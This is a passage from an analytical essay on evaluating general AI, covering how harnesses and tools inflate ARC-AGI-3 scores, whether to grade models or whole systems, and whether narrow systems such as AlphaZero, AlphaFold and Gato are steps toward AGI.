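The 62.7% is therefore the better number for comparing Astra with another company's model, and the 99.9% is a better guide to what OpenAI's own product could do with such games. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Mixing harnesses this way makes the improvement look like 92 points, when it is a still remarkable 55 with the same harness for both models.

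OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying Astra was "effectively reaching human parity" because it beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. That figure also comes from a run with the adapter.

### Who built the tool

A harness can supply a model's strategy as well as improve its memory. The Decoder reports on a test with Duke University that used a handwritten harness for Claude Opus 4.6. With it, the model scored 97.1% on a game that the people who wrote it already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained a strategy for the first game that did not carry over to the second. ARC Prize at first kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the engineers.

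This problem is much smaller for the Provider Adapter. OpenAI uses the same features for ordinary conversations and programming, and they include no instructions for getting through a maze. Astra also got its score on games that ARC Prize keeps private. It seems fair to credit the 99.9% to the system as a whole, though not to the model alone.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to navigate, then others to handle combat, predict where patrols would move, and check those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers couldn't run code. That is the right way to compare Astra with people. But a report card should also record who made each tool, because writing a patrol predictor for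 an unfamiliar game takes far more general ability than running a solver somebody else wrote.

Software companies have made even larger claims for their harnesses. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its own development kit, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The higher figure is presumably for the public games, since outsiders can't test on the private ones. If it is right, the games can't distinguish Opus 5 from Astra when both use elaborate harnesses, although one scored about twice as high as the other with the plain harness. That is a good reason to keep testing with the plain harness, even if nobody would use it for real work.

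### Capability contortions

Even without outside help, one of a system's abilities can sometimes hide a weakness in another by doing part of its job. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a capability contortion. One of their two examples is using a long context, the text a model can read at once, in place of lasting memory. For example, people paste in a whole collection of computer code or months of messages.

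This can work well for an afternoon, but the amount of reading grows quickly. Suppose an assistant's job produces 20,000 tokens of messages and documents a day, and the assistant rereads the whole record at the end of each day. After 50 days the record is a million tokens long, and the assistant has read 25.5 million tokens in total. After 100 days it has read 101 million. Doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the reading, unless the software can reuse some of the work from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a very long context can overload the model's attention, and they conclude that the approach fails for tasks that build up days or weeks of experience.

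Compaction keeps the record short by throwing away detail. Choosing what to discard is fairly easy in a game with one goal. It is harder in an office, where a supplier's passing remark in March about moving to a new warehouse may turn out to explain a late delivery in August.

Their other example is using search to make up for unreliable recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training (GPT-5 earned none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts), and it has no memory of its own experiences that it can update. Searching private documents helps a little with the second weakness, but the system is still looking up facts in a database.

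Using search also requires knowing what to search for. A doctor can look up the treatment for a rare disease once she has thought of the disease, but she may think of it only because a patient's cough and rash remind her of someone she saw last year. A search can't find that earlier case unless someone recorded it, and even then she needs a reason to look.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore switch off external tools, such as internet search, in their card's tests for made-up facts, memory storage and working memory for text. They warn that people may otherwise mistake these workarounds for real breadth and misjudge when AGI will arrive.

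### Notebooks and calculators

Relying on a tool doesn't rule out general intelligence. People use notes and calculators too, and nobody thinks an accountant is less intelligent because she uses a spreadsheet. That doesn't settle what grade to give, though. If a psychologist takes the spreadsheet away to test whether she can do arithmetic, the accountant will probably still manage with pencil and paper, only more slowly, whereas GPT-5 can't recall an earlier conversation at all without its text.

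A closer comparison is a person with severe amnesia who keeps a diary. The diary can remind her of a dentist appointment, but it won't help much when a new neighbor greets her in the street, and it is useless if she doesn't think to open it. It replaces part of what memory does for other people, and the size of that part matters more than whether the replacement is inside her head.

Researchers can measure this for a machine by running all the memory tests on the Hendrycks card with the substitute switched on. A system of saved notes that passed all of them would deserve the points, even if it worked nothing like human memory.

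Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept added parts in principle. They suggest that true long-term memory might be an added module, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that could keep changing as the system gains experience. But their rule against external tools leaves it unclear whether a tester should switch off a product's built-in notes or count them as its memory.

### The case for grading the whole system

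Burnell and colleagues want to grade a system with all its built-in tools and modules. They expect that separating the model from the rest of the system will become less and less practical, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. A grade for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product that people use.

They admit that this can change what a test measures. If a question about a historical event is supposed to test memory, but the system can look the event up online, the question tests its ability to search instead. At a minimum, they propose giving the human sample the same tools.

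Letting people search too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Nearly everyone may get the date of the Congress of Vienna right, and the result won't show who knew it. The test may still be worth running, with the grade recorded under tool use, because the DeepMind framework counts tool use as a separate ability, a kind of generation. Some tools also have no human version. Testers can't give a volunteer a feature that preserves hidden reasoning, for example, although she already has something like it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testers will have to settle these questions separately for each test.

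Another Google DeepMind paper, by Morris and colleagues and with some of the same authors, takes the opposite default. It measures jaggedness by comparing the model alone with people who have no tools. Morris and colleagues call this a simplification, since models and people will usually both have calculators and search engines, and they concede that the jaggedness of the complete product may matter more in practice. When a chatbot can't multiply, whether the model or a missing calculator is to blame matters to a researcher who wants to improve it, but not to a user.

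*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) goes further and treats software around the model as a necessary part of any AGI. It argues that some failures occur because nothing checks the model's answers or keeps track of its work, and that a bigger model won't fix them. The evidence comes from CausalT5k, a benchmark on cause and effect. Leading models score at least 96% on the benchmark's safety measure for questions about what tends to occur together, such as whether people who take a drug recover more often. Their scores fall to between 20% and 75% on questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug. The gap is wider for more capable models.

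The paper makes a testable prediction that no model will narrow this gap to ten points through greater size or more training in reasoning alone, but that adding the right software to an unchanged model will close most of it. The first half is riskier because, even if the software works, a later model might still learn to do the same checking by itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test, but scores on its Standard harness rose steeply with very little software around the models.

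### Metaculus and the "unified" system

Anyone who grades a whole system has to decide where it ends. The forecasting site Metaculus faced this choice in a question about when the first "weakly general AI" will become publicly known. To qualify, a system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test by conversing like a person. It must also work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences called Winograd schemas, score at the 75th percentile on the SAT math section from images of the pages, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours' worth of play.

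A single "unified" system has to do all of this. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. According to the resolution text, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", and isn't really an extra test of introspection. Metaculus's question about the first general AI system sets harder tasks and has a similar clause.

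A single network that has learned all four tasks would clearly be unified, unlike a menu that starts one of four separate programs. Suppose instead that a language model handles the conversation, the pronouns and the exam, and passes the game to another program, which sends back a description of every room. The model could report its progress and name the objects on the screen, as the text requires, but the system would still arguably be a set of specialized parts. People who agree about everything it can do could therefore still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

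Forecasters with the same expectations about the technology can make very different forecasts if they disagree about how judges will interpret the word "unified". Suppose two forecasters both think there is an 80% chance that some system will pass the four tests by a certain date. One is 90% confident that the judges would accept such a system as unified, so her forecast is 72%. The other is only 50% confident, so his is 40%.

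*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was a play-money market based on the Metaculus milestone, though it also required industry experts to agree that someone had reached it. One trader bet 500 units on "no", citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

### General competence from many specialized systems

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would draw the boundary much more widely. It defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and argues that the first AGI may be a patchwork of agents, none of which is an AGI. One agent might find documents, another analyze them and a third write software, and some would have access to accounts or machines that others lacked. The general intelligence would belong mainly to the group. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) summarizes this idea by describing general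 capability as a property of the network of interactions rather than of any agent in it.

The patchwork argument builds partly on Eric Drexler's 2019 idea of comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of specialized services that together could do the work people expect from a single general agent. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could respond to a task that none of its existing members can do, unlike a switchboard connected to a fixed set of a thousand programs.

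*Distributional AGI Safety* compares such groups of agents to corporations. A company can design and build an airliner, which no single employee could do alone. The comparison is helpful, but a company's employees all have general intelligence, and they use it whenever the official procedure doesn't cover something. An engineer who gets a drawing in the wrong units notices and phones the sender to sort it out. Agents that are each good at one thing may not notice, and the error would then pass to the next agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a group of narrow systems can cope with situations that none of its designers foresaw.

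A report card could help answer this by treating the network as the system. The tester would give the network tasks that need several agents and change the rules partway through. The tester would also teach it a new skill and see which agents can use the skill afterward. If the network did all of this as well as a capable adult, its general competence would be hard to deny, although it would probably fail the Metaculus clause. If it succeeded only on jobs someone had already divided up for it, it would be a well-organized collection of narrow systems.

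Grading agents only one at a time could miss a patchwork AGI, a group of specialists that each have large gaps in ability but together have none. This is the main worry in *Distributional AGI Safety*, since most safety research assumes that AGI will be a single system. A network is also harder to grade because its membership can change. If the agent that checks the figures is removed because its owner withdraws it, an earlier grade no longer describes the network, so the card needs a date and a list of members.

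### Removing one tool at a time

The sensible rule is to publish grades for the complete system, for the model with no tools, and for the system with each tool removed in turn. These invented results for an assistant with three tools show what the extra grades add:

| Tools available | Remembering a story for two days | Historical facts | Long calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes, search and code | 80% | 95% | 99% |
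| search and code (no notes) | 5% | 95% | 99% |
| notes and code (no search) | 80% | 60% | 99% |
| notes and search (no code) | 80% | 95% | 97% |
| none | 5% | 60% | 70% |

The assistant's memory for stories depends almost entirely on its notes, and 35 points of its score for historical facts come from search. In the last column, its score for long calculations falls by only two points when it can't run code, but it falls to 70% when it has no tools at all. When it couldn't run code, it was probably using search to find a calculator online, so the small drop isn't good evidence that the model itself is good at long calculations. Because one tool can substitute for another, the table needs the bottom row, which removes every tool, as well as the rows that remove one at a time.

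This rule requires *n* + 2 runs for a system with *n* tools, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. With five tools, that is 7 runs instead of 32. Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so seven would cost about $120,000 to $350,000. That is expensive for a nonprofit but a small expense for a company that has just trained a leading model. If two tools seem to substitute for each other, one more run with both removed will usually show whether they do.

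Each grade also needs a label showing which tools the system used. ARC Prize already reports results from its two harnesses separately, leaves tools such as code execution off by default, and declares any that it turns on. For a full card, testers should also give the people in the human sample the same tools where possible. The card should state whether each tool came with the product, was written by the model during the test, or was built by someone who knew what the test would be.

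Removing a tool can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it tests them under conditions they never trained for. A lifelong spreadsheet user would also do badly in her first hour with pencil and paper. The tester should let the system practice without the tool on tasks outside the test before grading it, if the budget allows.

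Outside testers can't remove some parts of a system. A company may build search so deeply into a product that no setting turns it off, or may not disclose that it is there. The tester can then grade only the complete product, and should leave the other rows of the card's table blank instead of crediting the whole score to the model.

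## Systems that extend one ability, and whether they are steps toward AGI

People often call a system a step toward AGI when it does one thing better than any earlier machine. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), for example, called the game program AlphaZero and an early version of the protein program AlphaFold "remarkable steps towards General AI", though it said AlphaZero was still a long way from AGI. Nobody appears to have graded such systems on a report card, but their developers have described the systems' inputs and outputs in enough detail to estimate their grades.

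### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a predicted result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search then plays out many continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't tried much. The share of the search that goes to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, which is usually better than the network's own because the search has looked ahead.

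The program plays both sides of a game this way until the rules decide who won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ

plus a small term that limits the size of the parameters. Here *z* is the actual result, *v* the predicted one, *p*ₐ the network's probability for move *a* and *π*ₐ the search's. Suppose the network predicted 0.2 and its side won, so the first part is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. It gave two moves 50% each, while the search preferred one of them by 80 to 20. That makes the second part 0.69, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network agreed with the search. A better network makes the next search better, and the better search then gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

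AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialized processors to generate the practice games.

AlphaZero would presumably score 0 out of 100 on the Hendrycks card, because the tests consist of text, pictures and sound, and AlphaZero accepts only board positions.

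AlphaZero's search and neural network help each other. Search alone faces too many possible continuations, and the network narrows them down so well that AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines cognitive synergy as cognitive processes helping each other past the points where they get stuck. AlphaZero's search and network fit this description, but they produce great strength at one game and no breadth. Goertzel's fuller version also requires the processes to handle different kinds of memory, such as facts, procedures and experiences, which AlphaZero doesn't have.

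DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random parameters, so nothing the chess copy learned could help with shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, which needed almost no changes between games, but each trained copy plays only one game, as Stockfish does.

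### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts the shape from the protein's amino-acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

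The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for pairs of amino acids, and it repeatedly passes information between them. DeepMind also designed the network around facts of geometry. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter) and B and C are 4 apart, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. The network updates its information about each pair using the other two pairs in a triangle like this one, so that the distances tend to be consistent.

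In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold was also accurate on proteins unlike any whose structure was known, so it generalizes well within its domain. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

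AlphaFold would also score zero on the Hendrycks card, because users can query it only about proteins. Even if it could take a letter as input, what it has learned about geometry wouldn't help it translate the letter.

AlphaZero should not get points for planning just because it looks many moves ahead, and AlphaFold should not get points for metacognition just because its reliability estimates correlate at 0.76 with its real accuracy. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, warns against "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for naming parts of a program after human abilities. He suggested calling the part something like "G0034" and then checking whether it does what the human word implies. AlphaZero's search can't plan a trip, and AlphaFold can't judge whether it knows the capital of Peru, so both fail that test.

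### Gato

Gato is a harder case because it does hundreds of things. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained this one network to play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights. The training data was converted into one kind of sequence. Text became word fragments, pictures became patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each joint angle or motor force became one of 1,024 levels. Gato predicts the next item in the sequence, and software turns it into a word, a button press or a movement. Gato usually identifies its task from a recording of someone or something doing it well.

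Gato learned mostly by imitating the recorded play of specialist programs. On a scale where 0 is the score for random behavior and 100 is the specialist's score, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

Gato accepts text and pictures, so testers could give it many of the questions on the Hendrycks card. It would probably earn only a few points, because GPT-4, a far better language model, earned 27. Almost all of Gato's 604 tasks also involve games, mazes or simulated robots, which no row of the card covers.

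Reed and colleagues checked whether earlier training helped with new tasks. They removed four tasks from the training data of a smaller version, then retrained it on a limited number of demonstrations of each:

| New task | After training on all the other data | After training on text and pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| swinging up a pole on a cart | best result | no benefit |
| assembling parts with a simulated robot | best result, by a small margin | worse than no earlier training |
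| collecting apples in a 3D world | no better than training on similar 3D tasks alone | some benefit |
| an Atari boxing game | worse than no earlier training | worse than no earlier training |

Gato did much better when the new task was close to an old one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a program that started from scratch. But Gato had already trained on about 400,000 recordings of a robot stacking red on blue, so the gain is mainly transfer from one stacking task to another.

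Sharing a network also made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. They suggest that a bigger Gato would close the gap, and performance on tasks from the training data did improve steadily with size across the three versions they tested. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not fully benefit from its single framework.

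Some of Gato's tasks need two abilities at once, such as following a written instruction while moving through a grid. But Reed and colleagues didn't report any test that combined abilities from different parts of the training data. For example, they could have shown Gato a photograph of a man in a tie and instructed it to pick up the block that matched the tie's color with the robot arm. Gato can describe the photograph and move the arm, but nobody knows whether it could have used what it saw in the photograph to choose the block.

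### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model, from Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), is a more recent specialist that solves ARC puzzles, the colored grids that Chollet designed to test general intelligence. It has 7 million parameters, about 1/170 as many as Gato. It starts with a draft answer and working notes stored as numbers. It revises the notes several times, then revises the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times.

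According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the model solved 45% of the puzzles on the first ARC test and 8% on the second. A predecessor with almost four times as many parameters (27 million) had solved 40.3% on the first test. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) notes that this was already better than many commercial language models. The best language models have since scored above 97% on the first test and above 90% on the second.

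These are estimates of how all four systems would look on a card, since nobody has run the tests:

| System | In and out | Rows where it would score | Do its abilities help each other? | Outside its domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | board position in, move out | none | yes, within one game | needs a new copy, trained from scratch |
| AlphaFold | protein sequences in, atom positions out | none | yes, within one problem | accepts no other kind of problem |
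| Gato | text, pictures and sensor readings in, text and actions out | perhaps a few points for language and vision | sometimes, mostly between similar tasks | needs demonstrations and retraining |
| Tiny Recursive Model | colored grids in, colored grid out | none | its notes and draft answer improve each other | accepts no other kind of problem |

A report card on generality isn't meant to measure usefulness. AlphaFold has probably been more useful than many systems that would outscore it.

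### Two meanings of "step"

A system can be a step toward AGI because it is more general than earlier systems, or because its method later becomes part of a more general system. A report card can only test for generality, since usually nobody knows when a system comes out whether its method will be useful later.

Some of AlphaZero's method appears in the training of later language models, although AlphaZero itself is no more general than the chess programs it beat. It learned without human examples, by playing games against itself that could be scored by the rules. Reinforcement learning on math problems is similar because a program marks the language model's answers. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers also train models on puzzles generated by models, which would be even closer to self-play because the supply of puzzles is endless.

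AlphaZero's tree search has been harder to carry over to language models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had tried a similar search while developing its R1 reasoning model and couldn't get it to work at scale, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. Language models therefore seem to use the general idea of practice with automatic marking, but mostly without the methods that made AlphaZero distinctive. That idea wasn't entirely new with AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues cite Arthur Samuel's work on a checkers program, published in 1967, as an earlier attempt to make programs that learn for themselves. The idea works best where a program can check the answer, so it is easier to apply to algebra than to writing.

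Jumper and colleagues took at least one part of AlphaFold's training from BERT, a language model. This part of the training hides pieces of the protein sequences and makes the network fill them in. AlphaFold's triangle updates were new, but they have no obvious use in a general system.

Gato was more general than earlier game-playing and robot-control programs, at least in the range of its tasks. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes it as the program trained on the most varied set of control tasks. It also notes that training such programs from scratch takes so much computation that researchers have started to build on pretrained models. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such agent, a language model that can read images and was trained further on robot arms, navigation, video games and computer interfaces. It beats or comes close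 to specialist systems on many tests, and it picks up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83% of the time. Researchers still train one network for many bodies and tasks, but they mostly no longer start from scratch as Gato did.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the mistake of treating an early success as evidence that a project will reach its goal the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such reasoning to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell uses the term for the first of her four fallacies about AI, the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, which one account hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM's quiz-show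 program Watson, which the company called "a first step into cognitive systems".

A monkey that climbs 20 meters up a tree does get closer to the moon, by about 0.000005% of the distance. Calling the climb a first step is silly because no tree is tall enough, so a better climber won't get much further. Someone who calls a system a first step toward AGI therefore has to show how far its method can go as well as how much it has achieved.

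Adams and colleagues point out that moving Watson from quiz questions to insurance or call-center work would have taken major reprogramming and a lot of human-scored data. They also quote John Laird and Robert Wray's warning that a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not be extendable to the rest.

Mitchell's point has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that progress on a narrow task need not be progress toward general intelligence, is clearly right, and AlphaZero's score of zero on the card is a good example. The strong version, that there is no continuum between the two, needs evidence. Burnell and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's levels of AGI as treating intelligence as both continuous and multidimensional. If intelligence has many dimensions, a system can improve greatly on one without improving on the others, so a continuum can exist without every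 achievement being a step along it.

Mitchell, following Dreyfus, thinks that common sense has repeatedly been the obstacle on the supposed continuum from single-ability systems to AGI. She also thinks people misjudge which achievements matter because they go by what is hard for humans. DeepMind's researchers, for example, called Go one of the most challenging domains. Gary Marcus has pointed out that charades is easy for people but requires acting, language and understanding what other people are thinking. Charades would be a better test than Go of whether abilities work together.

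### The reply from language models

The best reply to the fallacy is one of Mitchell's own examples, GPT-3, which somebody had called a "step toward general intelligence". OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of ordinary text. Scaling up that kind of training, and later adding reinforcement learning and other training, led to models that write software, solve olympiad problems and read pictures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a clear trend away from systems like Deep Blue and toward general-purpose ones. GPT-3 and its training method both seem to have been steps toward general intelligence.

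GPT-3 is strong evidence that incremental work can produce breadth, but it is weaker support for counting AlphaZero or AlphaFold as steps toward AGI, because it was never narrow in the way they are. Predicting the next word is a single task, but doing it well across all kinds of text takes some grasp of grammar, geography, arithmetic and people's motives, so getting better at it keeps requiring more abilities. A chess program can keep improving without learning about anything outside chess. It is therefore useful to ask of any claimed step whether further improvement at the same task would force the system to become broader.

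Hindsight also makes the reply look stronger than it is. Mitchell describes several earlier methods hailed in the same way, from the perceptron of 1958, a simple neural network, to the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules written by specialists. Those who bet on GPT-3 were right, but most earlier bets of this kind were wrong. Past gains in breadth also don't show that the remaining gaps will close. GPT-5's total score on the Hendrycks card was more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing new memories.

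### Goertzel and Wigmore's argument

A system could also be a real step toward AGI and have nothing to show for it. In 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, tried to explain why researchers had not agreed on any test for being halfway to AGI. Goertzel was then developing an AGI design called OpenCog, so he had a direct interest in the answer. The argument goes like this:

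1. Human-level AGI depends on cognitive synergy among its components. Suppose it needs ten. A system with eight of them is badly impaired, and one with six can do hardly anything.
2. For any given task, somebody can build a system that is much simpler than those six components and does the task better.
3. So on any single test, a simple narrow system will beat the unfinished general one.
4. Test results therefore can't reveal partial progress toward AGI, and a project that lacks impressive early results may still be on the right path.

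They call a property of a system "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built, and call the combination of the first two steps "tricky cognitive synergy". One reason for the second step is that a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog, but that they haven't proved anything and that no one has a real list of ten components.

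### Would six components out of ten be nearly useless?

The answer depends on how many components a typical task needs. Suppose each task needs *m* of the ten, every combination of *m* is equally common, and a task fails if any component it needs is missing. A system with *k* components can then do this share of the tasks:

C(*k*, *m*) / C(10, *m*)

where C(*k*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *k*.

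| Components each task needs | Tasks possible with 8 of 10 | Tasks possible with 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 33% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% |
| 8 | 2% | 0% |

If most tasks need only two components, an unfinished system should be quite useful and its progress easy to see. Goertzel and Wigmore's example works only if tasks need about five or more components.

Some evidence from people supports this. In the comments on the post, Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, writes that planning draws on several processes, so it is hard to tell which one an injury has damaged. But people with severe amnesia can still hold a good conversation, and GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no ability to store new memories. Tasks that fit into one sitting seem to need fewer components than a job that lasts a year, so the first step of the argument may be right only for the longer job.

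### Does a narrow system always win?

Gato supports the second step of the argument, since a network of the same size did much better at Atari when trained only on Atari. The Tiny Recursive Model supports it even more clearly. It has only a few million parameters, yet for a while it beat many commercial language models on ARC, a benchmark meant to resist narrow methods.

The lead didn't last, and general models now solve about twice as many of the puzzles on the first ARC test. General systems can also do better when data are scarce, as Gato did when it learned to stack a blue object on a green one. A specialized system could probably have caught up with enough demonstrations, but somebody would have had to collect them. Reed and colleagues add that general methods that make better use of computing power have tended to overtake specialized ones eventually. Someone may still be able to build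 a better narrow system for any given task, but that matters less if nobody does or if the general system is already good enough.

The argument also has a logical gap, because a different narrow system could win each test. AlphaZero would beat Gato at chess and AlphaFold would beat it at predicting protein structures, but Gato would beat both at describing a photograph.

### Wallace's reply

In an email discussion that Goertzel copied into the comments, Russell Wallace wrote that partial progress toward AGI is hard to measure "because of the G", meaning "general". A system that does very well on one test may be unable to do anything else, so he considered a compound test of many different tasks the only fairly reliable measure.

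Goertzel answered that someone could pass a compound test with a set of specialized programs, one for each task, and that the result would also depend on how the tester weighted the tasks. Another participant, Richard Loosemore, suggested looking at how a system had acquired its skills, but Goertzel pointed out that a developer could program in all the skills and have the system reveal them gradually.

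He did see promise in a test made of varied tasks that no developer knows in advance, where the tester watches the systems learn. A calculation shows why that helps. Suppose a grab-bag scores 95% on tasks its builders prepared for and zero on all others. An unfinished general system scores 50% on the announced tasks and 40% on new ones. If a fraction *f* of the tasks is new, the two systems tie when

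95(1 − *f*) = 50(1 − *f*) + 40*f*

which gives *f* = 0.53. If every task is announced, the grab-bag wins by 45 points. Once slightly more than half are new, the general system wins, although neither system has changed.

Wallace's reply therefore works if the compound test includes enough surprises, but Goertzel's problem with weights remains because someone still has to decide which surprises count. In the survey *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) still described measures of partial progress as more controversial than tests for full AGI.

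### Whether language models escape the argument

Language models have improved gradually and unevenly, and they were useful long before anyone could plausibly call them complete. If they are unfinished general systems, their easily visible partial progress is evidence against the argument.

A defender of Goertzel and Wigmore could answer that language models are a huge collection of separate skills learned from text, and that an unfinished AGI would look much less impressive. This is hard to accept in full, since training a model on one subject sometimes improves its performance on others. But it could still be right, because much of that improvement may come from skills the model already had.

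It seems more likely that language models escape the argument because of how developers make them. Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind a team that builds one component at a time, so an incomplete system might have six finished parts and four missing ones. Training a language model improves many abilities together, which is closer to having ten parts that all work badly at first and then get better. They do say that the same problem could arise in a system that has no separate parts and whose properties vary continuously, but they don't show that it would.

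Goertzel also predicted in the comments that AGI programs would do very badly on a test of varied, unannounced tasks until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, and then improve steadily. ARC-AGI-3 resembles that test, though all its tasks are small games and developers have known the format since 2025. The best published score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, which looks a lot like the jump he described.

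But steady improvement could produce the same curve. Suppose a game level requires exploring, working out the rules, guessing the goal and planning, and a model does each correctly with probability *q*. If the four are independent, it completes the level with probability *q*⁴. As *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of completing the level rises from 0.8% to 13% to 66%. Counting only completed levels would miss most of the early progress that separate tests of the four abilities would show. Goertzel's explanation would be the better one if the models' scores on the separate abilities had stayed flat until the summer of 2026 and then shot up. ARC Prize's scores don't separate the four abilities, so we can't tell from them which explanation is better.
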